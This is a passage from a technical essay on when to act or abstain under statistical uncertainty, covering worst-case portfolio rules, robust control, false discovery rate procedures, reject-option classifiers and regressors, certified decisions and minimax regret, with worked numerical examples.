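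Suppose two stocks have forecasts of 0.6% and 0.1%, each with a standard error of 0.4%, and the correlation between the forecast errors is 0.9. Both 95% intervals include zero, so an investor who uses the box holds neither stock. Yet the difference between the two averages is fairly well known. Its standard error is

√(0.4² + 0.4² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.4²) = 0.18%

and its 95% interval runs from about 0.15% to 0.85%.

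An ellipsoid takes the correlation into account. Let C be the covariance matrix of the forecast errors. The ellipsoid contains every list of averages μ for which

(μ − ẑ)′C⁻¹(μ − ẑ) ≤ κ²

With two assets, κ = 2.45 gives 95% joint coverage. A portfolio's worst-case expected return is then w′ẑ − κ√(w′Cw), which is its forecast return minus κ times the standard error of that forecast. In the example, buying a dollar of the first stock and shorting a dollar of the second has a worst-case expected return of 0.06%, so the investor takes at least a small position.

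Common shocks make such correlations normal. With one common factor, the leading error in each forecast is the stock's exposure times the same average surprise. An investor who buys $1.50 of a stock with an exposure of 1 and shorts $1 of a stock with an exposure of 1.5 cancels this error, but the worst case over the box still includes the full worst-case loss on both positions.

An ellipsoid also changes how the investor abstains. If C has an inverse, √(w′Cw) has a kink only where every holding is zero. She therefore stays out of all the risky assets if the ellipsoid contains the point where every average is zero, and otherwise usually holds at least a little of each.

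The ellipsoid's weakness is that it needs a good estimate of C. An analyst could extend the closed-form standard error to covariances, but with 500 stocks and 240 months of data, at least 260 independent portfolios would then have an estimated standard error of exactly zero. An investor who took those estimates literally could make enormous bets on these portfolios. The box avoids this problem by ignoring the correlations, but it makes the investor too cautious about hedged positions. Garlappi and colleagues allow an intermediate approach, in which different subsets of assets have different degrees of uncertainty.

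### Without a riskless asset

A fund that must stay fully invested in stocks cannot abstain from all of them, because its weights have to add up to 1. Liao and colleagues solve the case of two stocks. While the fund holds both, the worst case costs it q₁w + q₂(1 − w), where w is the weight of the first stock. The best weight is

w = plug-in weight − (q₁ − q₂)/(γD)

where D is the variance of the difference between the two returns. Only the difference between the half-widths matters. A fund that is equally unsure about both stocks holds the plug-in portfolio, however wide the intervals are.

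Suppose two stocks have forecast returns of 0.6% and 0.5%, standard deviations of 5% and a correlation of 0.5. With γ = 2, the plug-in weights are 70% and 30%. If the standard errors of the forecasts are 0.4% and 0.2%, deciding by the worst case cuts the first stock's weight to 43% at the 50% confidence level. At the 95% level, the fund holds only the second stock.

The condition for short positions is stricter. The fund shorts the first stock only if its plug-in weight is below −(q₁ + q₂)/(γD), because shorting one stock means holding more than 100% in the other, and in the worst case the shorted stock's return is at the top of its interval while the other's is at the bottom.

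*Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty* describes shrinkage towards the minimum-variance portfolio when there is no riskless asset. The difference comes from the shape of the uncertainty set. When the forecasts are simple averages of past returns, their errors have the same correlations as the returns. If the set is an ellipsoid, the worst-case loss from these errors then depends only on the portfolio's variance, so greater uncertainty leads to a less variable portfolio.

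### Penalising distance instead of limiting it

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted another form of worst-case reasoning from robust control, a branch of engineering. Their decision maker starts with a benchmark model and considers alternatives at any distance from it, but a penalty that grows with distance gives remote alternatives less influence on the decision. The distance is relative entropy, which equals (μ − ẑ)²/(2σ²) for two normal distributions with means μ and ẑ and the same variance σ².

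Liao and colleagues discuss a portfolio version by Anderson and Cheng (2016). If only the average is in doubt, the investor chooses w to maximise the lowest value, over all μ, of

wμ − (γ/2)w²σ² + (μ − ẑ)²/(2τσ²)

where a larger τ means more aversion to uncertainty. The lowest value occurs at μ = ẑ − τσ²w. Substituting this gives

wẑ − ((γ + τ)/2)w²σ²

which is the ordinary mean-variance problem with a risk aversion of γ + τ. With both set to 2, the investor in the running example holds 60% of her wealth in the stock instead of 120%. She abstains only if the forecast is exactly zero, because the average she fears moves back towards the forecast as her position shrinks.

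Like the plug-in rule, this solution ignores the standard error. Liao and colleagues correct this by first combining the forecast with a prior. One possible prior is the earlier assumption that true averages cluster around zero, which halved the best guess to 0.3%. With that prior, the holding would fall to about 30%. As the standard error grows, the holding approaches the one based on the prior alone, but there is still no range of forecasts for which she does nothing.

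Replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on relative entropy restores abstention. *Ambiguity with Machine Learning* (Ghysels, Qian and Raymond, 2021) presents both versions. Under the limit, the investor considers only models whose entropy relative to the benchmark is at most η. If the variance is known, the averages of these models lie in an interval of half-width σ√(2η) around the forecast, so the one-asset rule applies with q = σ√(2η).

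Hansen and Sargent showed that the penalty and the limit are two ways of writing the same problem, but the τ that matches a given limit depends on the forecast. For a positive forecast above q, it equals γq/(ẑ − q), which grows without bound as the forecast falls towards the edge of the no-action range. An investor who keeps τ fixed therefore follows a different rule from one who keeps the limit fixed.

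For their own portfolios, Ghysels and colleagues use a smooth rule that does depend on the standard error. With one asset it is

w = ẑ/(γσ² + δ × SE²)

where δ measures aversion to uncertainty. With several assets, the full covariance matrix of the forecast errors takes the place of SE², so the rule also allows for correlated errors. It never abstains, and it reacts weakly to uncertainty unless δ is very large. Even with δ = 100, fifty times the risk aversion, the holding in the running example falls only from 120% to 91%.

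Robust control need not reduce overall risk-taking. Xepapadeas and Vardas (2004), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings*, found that an uncertainty-averse investor could put a larger share of her wealth in risky assets than an investor who is only risk-averse. With two risky assets, she holds more of one and less of the other.

### Keeping the status quo

In *Knightian Decision Theory*, a 1986 working paper, the economist Truman Bewley gives a different account of how Ellsberg's kind of uncertainty leads to inaction. He drops the assumption that people can rank every pair of options and adds an assumption of inertia, under which a person leaves the status quo only for something she prefers to it. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares his rule with the max-min rule, using the same set of probabilities for both. Under Bewley's rule, one option beats another only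 if it has the higher expected utility for every probability in the set, whereas the max-min rule compares the lowest expected utility of each option.

For an investor who starts with no position, the two rules have the same no-action range. If the interval includes zero, any purchase or short sale loses under some plausible average. Outside that range, Bewley's rule is less definite than the max-min rule. At the 50% confidence level in the running example, every holding up to 132% of wealth beats holding nothing under all the averages in the interval. Holdings below 66% are worse than 66% under all of them, so Bewley's rule leaves everything from 66% to 132% acceptable. Under the max-min rule, the investor holds 66%, the smallest of these.

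The rules differ much more for an investor who already owns the stock. Suppose she has 80% of her wealth in it and uses the 95% interval, from −0.18% to 1.38%. The max-min rule ignores what she owns, so she sells everything. Under Bewley's rule she keeps the 80%, because selling would be a mistake if the true average were 1.38% and buying more would be a mistake if it were −0.18%. She would keep any position from 37% of her wealth short to 277% long.

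Abstaining therefore means not trading the stock under Bewley's rule and not holding it under the other. Bewley's rule suits an investor with high trading costs, or a doctor who would need good evidence to change a treatment already under way. But it also lets an owner who bought for poor reasons keep the stock as long as the interval is wide. According to Ghysels and colleagues, Bewley later showed that a confidence interval can measure uncertainty about estimated parameters, which gives some support to using one as the set.

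### Worst-case regret

An investor can also plan for the worst case and still never abstain. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that their theorem concerns the worst loss, and not the worst regret, a criterion that Leonard Savage had suggested. Regret is the gap between the result of the chosen holding and the result of the best holding for the true average. In the one-asset problem it equals

(γσ²/2) × (w − μ/(γσ²))²

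The investor regrets missing a good stock as much as owning a bad one. Her largest regret is always at one end of the interval, and she minimizes it by choosing the holding that is best for the midpoint. The midpoint is the forecast, so she holds the plug-in 120% however wide the interval is.

Her case shows that abstention comes from the kink in the worst-case loss, not from caution in general. Each dollar carries a cost of q, however small the position. Under a squared penalty, the cost per dollar shrinks toward zero with the position, so the penalty reduces a holding but never eliminates it. An investor who wants a no-action range must judge even her first dollar by the worst average in the interval, or face another cost proportional to the position, such as a trading fee.

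## Abstaining by hypothesis test or by a limit on error

The worst-case rule contains a hypothesis test. An investor who uses it with a 95% interval holds nothing when the forecast ẑ lies between −q and q. If q is 1.96 standard errors, this happens exactly when

|ẑ| / SE ≤ 1.96

which is also when a two-sided test at the 5% level does not reject the hypothesis that the true average is zero. Liao and colleagues interpret their one-asset formula this way.

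The simple rule described earlier uses the same test but takes the full plug-in amount whenever the test rejects. For the running example with γ = 2 and a standard error of 0.4%, the table shows how much mean-variance value an investor loses on average under each rule, compared with knowing the true average. Losses are percentages of wealth per month.

| True average | Plug-in rule | Test, then plug-in amount | Worst-case rule |
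|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16% | 0.04% | 0.002% |
| 0.6% | 0.16% | 0.32% | 0.30% |
| 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.19% | 0.76% |

Both cautious rules save money on a stock whose true average is zero and lose money on a moderately good one. With a true average of 0.6%, the test rejects only about 32% of the time, and the forecasts that pass average 1.04% because only forecasts that are too high can pass. An investor who then takes the plug-in amount holds about 209% of her wealth in the stock on average, when 120% would be best, while the worst-case investor holds about 52%. For an excellent stock, testing first loses much less money than the worst-case rule, because the worst-case rule still subtracts q from a forecast that is almost certainly positive.

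### Selecting from many stocks

If an investor runs a one-sided 5% test on each of 1,000 stocks whose true averages are all zero, she will select about 50 of them. The Bonferroni correction, which Liao and colleagues suggest for the worst-case rule, divides the 5% significance level by the number of stocks. With 500 stocks, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 3.89, so if the standard error is 0.4%, she would ignore any forecast below 1.56%.

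A less strict aim is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selections that are false, with the share counted as zero when there are no selections. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a procedure for this in 1995, and Liao and colleagues apply it to a fund that buys stocks but never sells short.

1. For each of the m stocks, divide the forecast by its standard error to get a t-statistic. Convert this to a one-sided p-value, the probability of a t-statistic at least that large if the true average were zero.
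2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the i-th smallest with iα/m, where α is the intended false discovery rate.
4. Find the largest i that meets its limit, and select the stocks with the i smallest p-values.

Here is an invented example with five stocks and α = 5%. The last column gives stricter limits that allow for any dependence between the tests.

| Stock | t-statistic | p-value | Limit | Limit for any dependence |
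|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.65 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0044 |
| B | 2.01 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.0088 |
| C | 1.91 | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.0131 |
| D | 1.74 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.0175 |
| E | 0.52 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.0219 |

C is the last stock to meet its limit, so the fund buys A, B and C, even though B misses its own limit. Separate 5% tests would also select D. The Bonferroni correction and the stricter limits would each select only A.

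### Common shocks and the false discovery rate

Liao and colleagues describe the procedure as "robust to cross-sectional dependence among tests". They cite Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, who proved something narrower. The ordinary procedure works if the t-statistics are independent or have a property called positive regression dependence. Roughly, a higher t-statistic for a stock whose true average is zero must never make high t-statistics for the other stocks less likely. For one-sided tests with normal errors, it is enough that each such stock's t-statistic has no negative correlation with any other. For all other kinds of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli replace α with

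α / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

This correction makes selection much stricter. The data that Liao and colleagues use contain about 3,663 stocks in an average month, which makes the sum 8.8. To select 1,000 of them at α = 5%, the weakest would need a t-statistic of 2.96, compared with 2.21 without the correction. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Bringing closure to FDR control*, derived a procedure that dominates the corrected one under any dependence. Where positive regression dependence holds, Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, offers a similar improvement on the ordinary procedure.

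The forecast errors of most pairs of ordinary stocks are probably positively correlated, as the condition requires, but a large universe will contain exceptions. The errors come mainly from common shocks, so the correlation between two errors depends on the two stocks' exposures to those shocks. Suppose monthly surprises in the market and in a value factor are independent, with standard deviations of 4.5% and 3%. If two stocks both have a market exposure of 1 but have value exposures of 1 and −1, their forecast errors have a correlation of 0.38. If their market exposures are 0.5 instead, the correlation is −0.28.

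Negative correlations between tests can push the false discovery rate above its intended level. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, constructed one-sided tests that share a common factor. If the tests were of stocks, those with a true average of zero would have a slight positive exposure to the factor, and the good ones would have a strong negative exposure. When the factor does unusually well in a sample, the good stocks drop out of the selection and those with a true average of zero replace them. This example shows that the worst-case false discovery rate is at least 8.1% when the intended rate is 5%. The share of false selections stays near 5% in half of all samples, but in about 0.7% of samples almost every selection is false.

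Lei's example needs a very particular arrangement of exposures. If a single factor caused all the forecast errors, each error divided by its standard error would be the same number, apart from its sign. Lyu and Wang (2026) proved in *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* that, for tests of that kind, the false discovery rate exceeds its intended level by at most about 13%, so 5% could become 5.7%. With seven or fewer tests, it does not exceed that level.

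A fund that only buys, and whose forecast errors come mostly from the market, probably gets a false discovery rate close to the intended one, because the correlations are mostly positive. The procedure is not robust to dependence in general.

An investor who also sells short needs two-sided tests, and for these even positive correlations don't guarantee that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate within the intended limit. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, gives a counterexample, found by GPT-5.6 Pro, in which the rate is above 1.04% when the intended rate is 1%. This disproved what statisticians had believed for about twenty years, that the procedure controls the rate for two-sided normal tests with any correlations. Lei then showed that the worst case at an intended 5% is at least 6.3%.

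Nobody knows whether the false discovery rate can grow without limit as the number of tests rises when the test statistics are normally distributed. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, ruled this out when correlations fade with distance, as they might along a genome. Correlations caused by shocks common to many companies do not fade this way. The bound is also loose. For 10,000 one-sided tests with correlations below 1% and an intended rate of 5%, it allows a rate of 73%, while the general result of Benjamini and Yekutieli allows at most 49%.

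Even a correct false discovery rate is only an average over samples. If 500 stocks all have a true average of zero, the false discovery rate is 5% whether their errors are independent or perfectly correlated, because the fund selects something in 5% of samples either way. In those samples, it usually selects only a stock or two if the errors are independent, but it buys all 500 if they are perfectly correlated.

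Liao and colleagues' fund buys only the K stocks with the highest forecasts among those that the procedure selects, and the guarantee does not cover this extra step. If the procedure selects 1,000 stocks and 50 of those selections are false, all 50 could be among the 100 stocks with the highest forecasts. This could easily happen if the standard errors are too small for unusual companies, because such companies can have both extreme forecasts and misleadingly small p-values.

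### Abstaining when the expected error is high

Machine-learning researchers usually start from a penalty for wrong answers instead of a hypothesis test. In the standard rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, a classifier abstains when the expected penalty for answering is greater than the penalty for abstaining. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and d for abstaining, and the most likely label is right with probability p. The expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the classifier should answer only if 1 − p is less than d.

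For example, suppose a classifier labels 100 medical images. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 images, 75% on each of another 30, and 55% on each of the last 10. If sending an image to a doctor counts as 0.3 of an error, the classifier should label the first 90 and send the last 10 to a doctor.

| Images answered | Expected error among answers | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 15 |
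| 90 | 11.7% | 13.5 |
| 100 | 15% | 15 |

*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes abstaining as a trade-off between coverage and risk. Coverage here means the share of cases answered, not the coverage of an interval, and risk means the average loss on the answered cases. A user can fix either the cost of abstaining or the share of cases to reject. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) argues that the cost is usually easier to specify. However, a hospital whose doctors have time to review only ten images a day knows what share to reject but may not know the cost.

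The same arithmetic applies to a language model that can either answer a question or say that it does not know. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −c and abstaining scores 0, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)c from answering. This is positive only when p exceeds c/(1 + c), so the model should answer when its chance of being right is more than 50% if c is 1, 75% if c is 3 and 90% if c is 9. On a test that does not penalise wrong answers, c is 0 and guessing is never worse than abstaining. The rule also requires calibrated probabilities. If c is 3 and the model answers questions on which it reports 80% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, it loses an average of 0.6 points per question.

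### Noisy outcomes and poorly known averages

In regression, the usual loss for answering is the squared error. If g were known exactly, the expected squared error at x would be the variance of the outcome noise, σ²(x). Under Chow's rule, the model would then abstain when σ²(x) is at least λ, the penalty for abstaining. *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (2024) points out that most regression models have no natural equivalent of a classifier's confidence score, so the analyst has to estimate this variance separately.

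A rule based on a noise limit and a rule based on a confidence interval can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose four stocks each have a forecast of 0.6%. The first rule abstains if the noise has a standard deviation of 10% or more, and the second abstains if the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| | Standard error 0.2% | Standard error 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Noise 5% | Both rules act | Only the noise rule acts |
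| Noise 15% | Only the interval rule acts | Both rules abstain |

Adding estimation uncertainty to the noise rule would make almost no difference here. The two stocks in the top row have expected squared errors of 25.04 and 25.36 squared percentage points, so both fall on the same side of any sensible limit.

The noise rule suits someone who has to state the outcome itself, such as a hospital that tells a family when a patient will go home. It suits an investor less well, because a noisy stock is still worth owning in small amounts if its average return is known to be positive.

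### Testing whether the noise is below a limit

The analyst has to estimate the noise variance σ²(x), and the estimate can be badly wrong where training cases are scarce. Noskov, Fishkov and Panov (2023), in *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing*, allow for this by testing the null hypothesis that σ²(x) is at least λ at each x. They predict only if the data reject it.

1. Estimate the average outcome at x and its noise variance from nearby training cases, giving closer cases more weight.
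2. Work out N, the effective number of nearby cases. If the method weights every case within a fixed distance equally, N is simply their number.
3. Answer only if the estimated variance is at most λ(1 − z√(2/N)), where z is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level.
4. Abstain in any case if there are too few training cases near x.

The third step uses the standard error of a variance estimated from N normal outcomes, which is σ²√(2/N). In the simulations, λ is 0.36. With 200 nearby cases, the rule makes a prediction only if the estimated variance is below 0.30, and with 50 it has to be below 0.24. With five or fewer, the rule always abstains because no estimate is low enough. Setting z to zero gives the plug-in version that Ahmed Zaoui and colleagues proposed in 2020, which makes no allowance for error in the estimated variance.

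Noskov and colleagues show that a rule of this kind can lose in two ways compared with an ideal rule that knows both g and σ²:

extra cost = expected (ĝ(x) − g(x))², counted only when the rule answers + |σ²(x) − λ| × probability of the wrong choice

Estimation uncertainty is the first term. The test requires more evidence where cases are scarce, so it also abstains in many of the regions where g is poorly known, although it does not measure estimation uncertainty directly.

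Their bound on the extra loss (Theorem 2) depends on how close the noise is to the limit λ. Where the noise is well below λ, the extra loss shrinks at the usual rate for estimating an average from nearby cases. Just below λ, it shrinks only at the rate 1/√N, because the test often abstains when it should answer. Where the noise is above λ, they conclude that the extra loss falls exponentially fast if the neighbourhoods are small enough, and that the plug-in version has a much weaker bound close to λ.

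The extra loss cannot fall exponentially when σ² equals the limit λ. In that case, the test by design allows a prediction in about 5% of samples, and each prediction has an estimation error of about λ/N, so the extra loss is about 0.05λ/N. The plug-in version makes a prediction in about half of samples, so its extra loss is about ten times as large, but it also falls in proportion to 1/N.

Noskov and colleagues generated 100 datasets for most settings in their simulations, where the noise rises smoothly with a single input and crosses the limit near x = 0.4. The extra loss fell quickly at x = 0.8 and x = 1.6, where the noise is too high, and very slowly at x = 0.3, where it is just low enough. With the plug-in version, the loss fell more slowly where the noise was too high. A stricter test had lower loss where it should abstain and higher loss where it should answer, so the choice of the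 test's level depends on which mistake is worse.

They also used two real datasets, one on noise from aircraft wings and one on computer activity. They put the 70% of cases with the lowest values of one input in one part and the rest in another, then swapped a fifth of each part. The test set therefore contained many cases unlike the training data. On the wing data, stricter tests gave a lower squared error for the same share of cases answered, but they could not reach a large share because they abstained in sparse regions. A rule that avoided unfamiliar inputs might have done as well, so this result does not show that the improvement came from testing the noise.

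The experiment on computer activity, with 8,192 cases and 12 inputs, adds to that doubt. Noskov and colleagues trained a small neural network and applied their test to the 50 outputs of its last hidden layer. The method clearly beat the plug-in version, but they had to reduce z to as low as 10⁻¹⁰ to see how the test's strictness affected the results. In 50 dimensions, the estimated density of training cases varies so much that even a tiny z rules out isolated points. The test probably works there as a filter for unfamiliar inputs, and its nominal 5% level means little.

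Clément Dombry and Zaoui later took a different approach in *Distributional regression with reject option* (2025). Their method predicts the whole distribution of the outcome and abstains where that distribution is most uncertain. The user chooses the share of cases to reject. The method uses labelled cases to estimate the uncertainty and unlabelled ones to set the cutoff, and it controls the rejection rate whatever the distribution of the data. A hospital could use this to match referrals to the number of doctors available, but if the uncertainty estimates are poor, the patients it refers will not be the ones whose outcomes are most uncertain, even if the number of referrals is right.

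## Choosing the confidence level and knowing what it guarantees

An investor who decides by the worst average in a confidence interval still has to choose the confidence level. In the running example with a risk aversion of 2, she holds none of the stock at the 95% level and puts 66% of her wealth in it at the 50% level. Most people would choose 95% out of habit. In *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Charles Manski (2019) objects that this habit comes from hypothesis testing, which limits the probability of an error without accounting for how much harm the error does. He expects people who base decisions on confidence sets to do better if they stop fixing the coverage in advance.

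The earlier draft *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions* (Manski, 2019) gives a hypothetical example. Patients with a certain cancer live for one year on average under the standard treatment. They would live for either four months or five years on average under a new treatment, but nobody knows which. Researchers run a trial with the usual error rates, a 5% chance of adopting the new treatment if it is worse and a 20% chance of rejecting it if it is better. The table shows the average regret, which is the probability of the wrong choice times the years of life lost as a result.

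| Better treatment | Cost of the wrong choice | Regret with the usual error rates | Regret with the rates swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 months | 0.03 years | 0.13 years |
| New | 4 years | 0.80 years | 0.20 years |

The usual test has a high chance of making the more serious mistake and a low chance of making the less serious one. Swapping the two error rates cuts the largest regret from 0.80 years to 0.20.

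### Certificates

Manski describes making decisions as if a set estimated from the data contained every plausible value of the truth. The worst-case rule does this with a confidence interval. *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) works out what such decisions guarantee.

Let θ be the unknown truth, such as a stock's true average return, and let L(a, θ) be the loss from action a. From the data, an analyst recommends an action δ and reports a number R. The number is a certificate if, whatever the truth is,

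P(L(δ, θ) ≤ R) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 5%, the recommended action loses at most R in at least 95% of repeated samples.

For any action, a confidence set gives a certificate R, the largest loss the action could cause for any θ in the set. If the set contains the true θ, the actual loss is at most R. A 95% confidence set contains the true θ in at least 95% of samples, so the bound holds at least that often. The worst-case rule picks the action with the smallest R.

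For the investor in the running example, the certificate is a lower limit on her mean-variance value. At the 50% level, she can invest fairly aggressively, and the guaranteed value is 0.11% of wealth a month. At the 75% level, she holds 28% of her wealth in the stock, and the guarantee falls to 0.02%. At the 95% level, she holds no stock, and the guarantee is zero.

Andrews and Chen also prove a converse (Theorem 1). For any certified decision, a worst-case decision over some confidence set does at least as well. That set consists of all values of θ for which the recommended action loses at most R. It contains the true θ whenever the certificate holds, so it is a 95% confidence set. The recommended action loses at most R anywhere in the set, so the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the set does too.

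"Better" here means a lower certificate, so the new action may still lose more than the old one. The theorem also applies to any confidence set at any level, so it gives no particular reason to choose 95%.

### Acting on a certificate

Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and the default action costs a known amount C. A hospital might score a network's decisions this way, with C as the cost of referring a patient to a specialist. Andrews and Chen consider a user who acts on a recommendation only when R is at most C. There are three possibilities:

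- If R is above C, she takes the default and loses C.
- If R is at most C and the certificate holds, she loses at most C.
- If R is at most C and the certificate fails, she could lose 1, which is 1 − C more than the default. This happens in at most a share α of samples.

Her expected loss is therefore at most

C + α(1 − C)

For C = 0.20 and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.24. Lowering α to 0.01 reduces the limit to 0.208, but it also raises the certificates, and she acts less often.

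The limit depends on the interval's actual coverage. A bias of one standard error reduces the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to about 83%, as calculated earlier, so α is about 0.17 and the limit is about 0.34.

The 95% guarantee applies to all cases together, including those where the user abstains, so it does not ensure that 95% of her actions are good. Suppose an analyst ignores the data. In a random 5% of cases he recommends a disastrous action and reports R = 0, and in the rest he reports R = 1. His certificates are valid because they fail only 5% of the time. The user acts only when he reports R = 0, so every action she takes is a disaster, and her expected loss is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24, exactly the limit.

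Always taking the default gives a loss of 0.20, which is less than 0.24. Andrews and Chen accept that someone who cares only about the worst case, and knows little else, would never act. The reason to act is that a competent analyst's certificates will often be far below C. Andrews and Chen show that the expected loss is also at most α plus the average of the smaller of R and C. If R is 0.05 in half of all cases and above 0.20 in the other half, this limit is 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.175, which is less than the 0.20 from always taking the default.

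The formula does not cover short sellers, because their losses have no upper limit. For such cases, Andrews and Chen use a different certificate, which keeps the average of L/R at or below 1. Acting only when R is at most C then keeps the expected loss at or below 2C, which is 0.40 for C = 0.20. This guarantee is much weaker, but it holds however large a single loss can be.

### Many options with unequal precision

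A certificate is harder to get when the user picks the best of many options, since the highest estimate is often the luckiest. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, score each policy by

estimate − k × standard error

and choose the policy with the highest score. They set k so that, in 95% of samples, the scores of all the policies lie below their true values at once. The score of the winner is then a valid lower limit without any further correction. For the earlier example of 1,000 worthless stocks with independent errors and a standard error of 0.4%, k would be about 3.9. The top forecast of 1.3% would have a lower limit of about −0.25%, so an investor using this rule would stay out.

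Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the rule to estimates of how much benefit American social programs deliver per dollar of net government spending. Among programs for adults over 25, an employment program has the highest estimate, 1.39, with a standard error of 1.11. Health insurance for single adults in Oregon has an estimate of 1.16, with a standard error of 0.04. Acting on the estimates alone would put the whole budget into the employment program, while the rule puts 97% into health insurance.

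| Age group and rule | Estimated benefit per dollar | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Over 25, highest estimate | 1.39 | −2.14 |
| Over 25, highest lower limit | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| 25 and under, highest estimate | 1.84 | 0.48 |
| 25 and under, highest lower limit | 1.64 | 0.76 |

For younger people, both of the leading programs are poorly measured. The rule splits the money about equally between the Head Start preschool program and a college grant in Wisconsin. Assuming the errors of the two estimates are independent, splitting the budget reduces the standard error from 0.47 to about 0.30.

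Andrews and Chen use the same idea to choose a language model to answer users' queries. They take ratings from Arena, where people compare two models' answers, and subtract a penalty for price. Among non-proprietary models in August 2026, GLM 5.3 had the highest price-adjusted rating, but its standard error was much larger than that of Mimo 2.5. Methods that maximise the lower limit therefore chose Mimo 2.5 and gave a better guarantee than methods designed to certify the top-rated model.

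The advantage appeared in only one of Andrews and Chen's eight comparisons. In the other seven, every method chose the same model. The advantage also depends on the penalty for price. Every method chose GLM 5.3 when they halved the penalty and Mimo 2.5 when they doubled it.

### Guarantees about the next outcome

A certificate built from a confidence interval for g(x) concerns an average, but a patient may care more about her own outcome. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, instead use prediction sets, which contain the next outcome with a stated probability. Their decision maker wants a utility of at least ν with 95% probability, where ν can differ between patients and should be as high as possible on average. They prove that applying the worst-case rule to a suitably designed prediction set achieves the best possible result.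 Their argument is essentially the one behind Andrews and Chen's theorem.

They tested a version of the rule on chest X-rays, using these utilities (a row for a fourth condition, lung opacity, is left out here):

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |

If a patient's prediction set contains "normal" and "COVID-19", the worst results of the four actions are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the rule selects more testing.

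A doctor who maximises expected utility might do nothing for a patient with a 30% chance of having COVID-19 and a 70% chance of being normal, because doing nothing has an expected utility of 7 and more testing has 5.2. In the experiment, a method that maximised expected utility took no action for more than 60% of the patients who had COVID-19. With α = 2%, Kiyani and colleagues' method reduced this share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%.

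A defender of expected utility has a good reply to this argument for the worst-case rule. If sending home a patient with COVID-19 is a disaster, its utility should not be 0 on a scale where an unnecessary quarantine scores 2. With a utility of −20 instead, doing nothing has an expected utility of 1, so the doctor orders more testing. By contrast, a 95% guarantee does not account for how bad the outcomes are in the remaining 5% of cases.

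### The expected-utility objection

Kiyani and colleagues note that a risk-neutral decision maker with calibrated probabilities should act as if those probabilities were correct. The same reasoning applies when an average return is poorly known. An expected-utility maximiser assigns a probability to each possible value of the true average and takes the mean. If her only choice is whether to buy a small, fixed amount of stock, she buys when the mean is positive. She buys at a mean of 0.3% whether she is sure of that figure or thinks the true average is equally likely to be −0.7% or 1.3%.

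Chernozhukov and colleagues accept this in an appendix. A risk-neutral person whose beliefs are centred on the estimates would set k to zero and ignore the standard errors. A risk-averse person would subtract something for imprecision. But for a common form of risk aversion, this penalty is negligible when the position is small enough, as it is in Dow and Werlang's example. She would therefore still buy a little of a poorly measured stock.

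She may have a no-action range for another reason. Suppose she believes, before seeing the forecast, that stocks like this one lose 0.1% a month on average after trading costs, with a standard deviation of 0.4% across stocks. She should buy only if the forecast, net of costs, is above

0.1% × SE² / 0.4²

Her threshold is 0.1% when the standard error is 0.4%, and 0.4% when the standard error is 0.8%. It rises because a noisier forecast does less to change her mind. If she had started out expecting a gain of 0.1%, she would buy even on a slightly negative forecast. She abstains because she is pessimistic about the stock, and the standard error only determines how high the forecast must be to overcome that pessimism.

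The weak point of this approach is the prior. Manski does not object to using one that the decision maker finds credible, but he points out that Bayesians have not agreed on what to use when she has none.

### Minimax regret

Without a prior, the user could look for the rule with the smallest maximum regret over all possible truths, an approach called minimax regret. Manski prefers it to applying the worst-case rule to every conceivable truth, which in treatment choice commonly means ignoring the trial data.

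Take a yes-or-no choice where acting gains t and not acting gains nothing. Measure t in standard errors, and suppose the estimate is normally distributed around it. The user acts if the estimate is above a threshold c. If t is positive, her mistake is failing to act, which costs t and happens with probability Φ(c − t), where Φ is the normal distribution function:

regret = t × Φ(c − t)

If t is negative, her mistake is acting, and the regret is |t| × Φ(−c − |t|).

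With c = 0, the regret is largest when t is about 0.75 or −0.75. The chance of a mistake is then 23%, so the regret is 0.75 × 0.23, or about 0.17. With c = 1.645, the threshold of a one-sided 5% test, the regret is largest at t = 1.46. The user then fails to act 57% of the time, so the regret is 1.46 × 0.57, or about 0.84. Testing first makes the largest regret about five times as large.

In the running example, where the standard error is 0.4%, the largest regret is 0.07% a month per dollar at stake for the minimax-regret investor and 0.33% for the investor who tests. The forecast of 0.6% is 1.5 standard errors above zero, so the minimax-regret investor buys and the one who tests does not.

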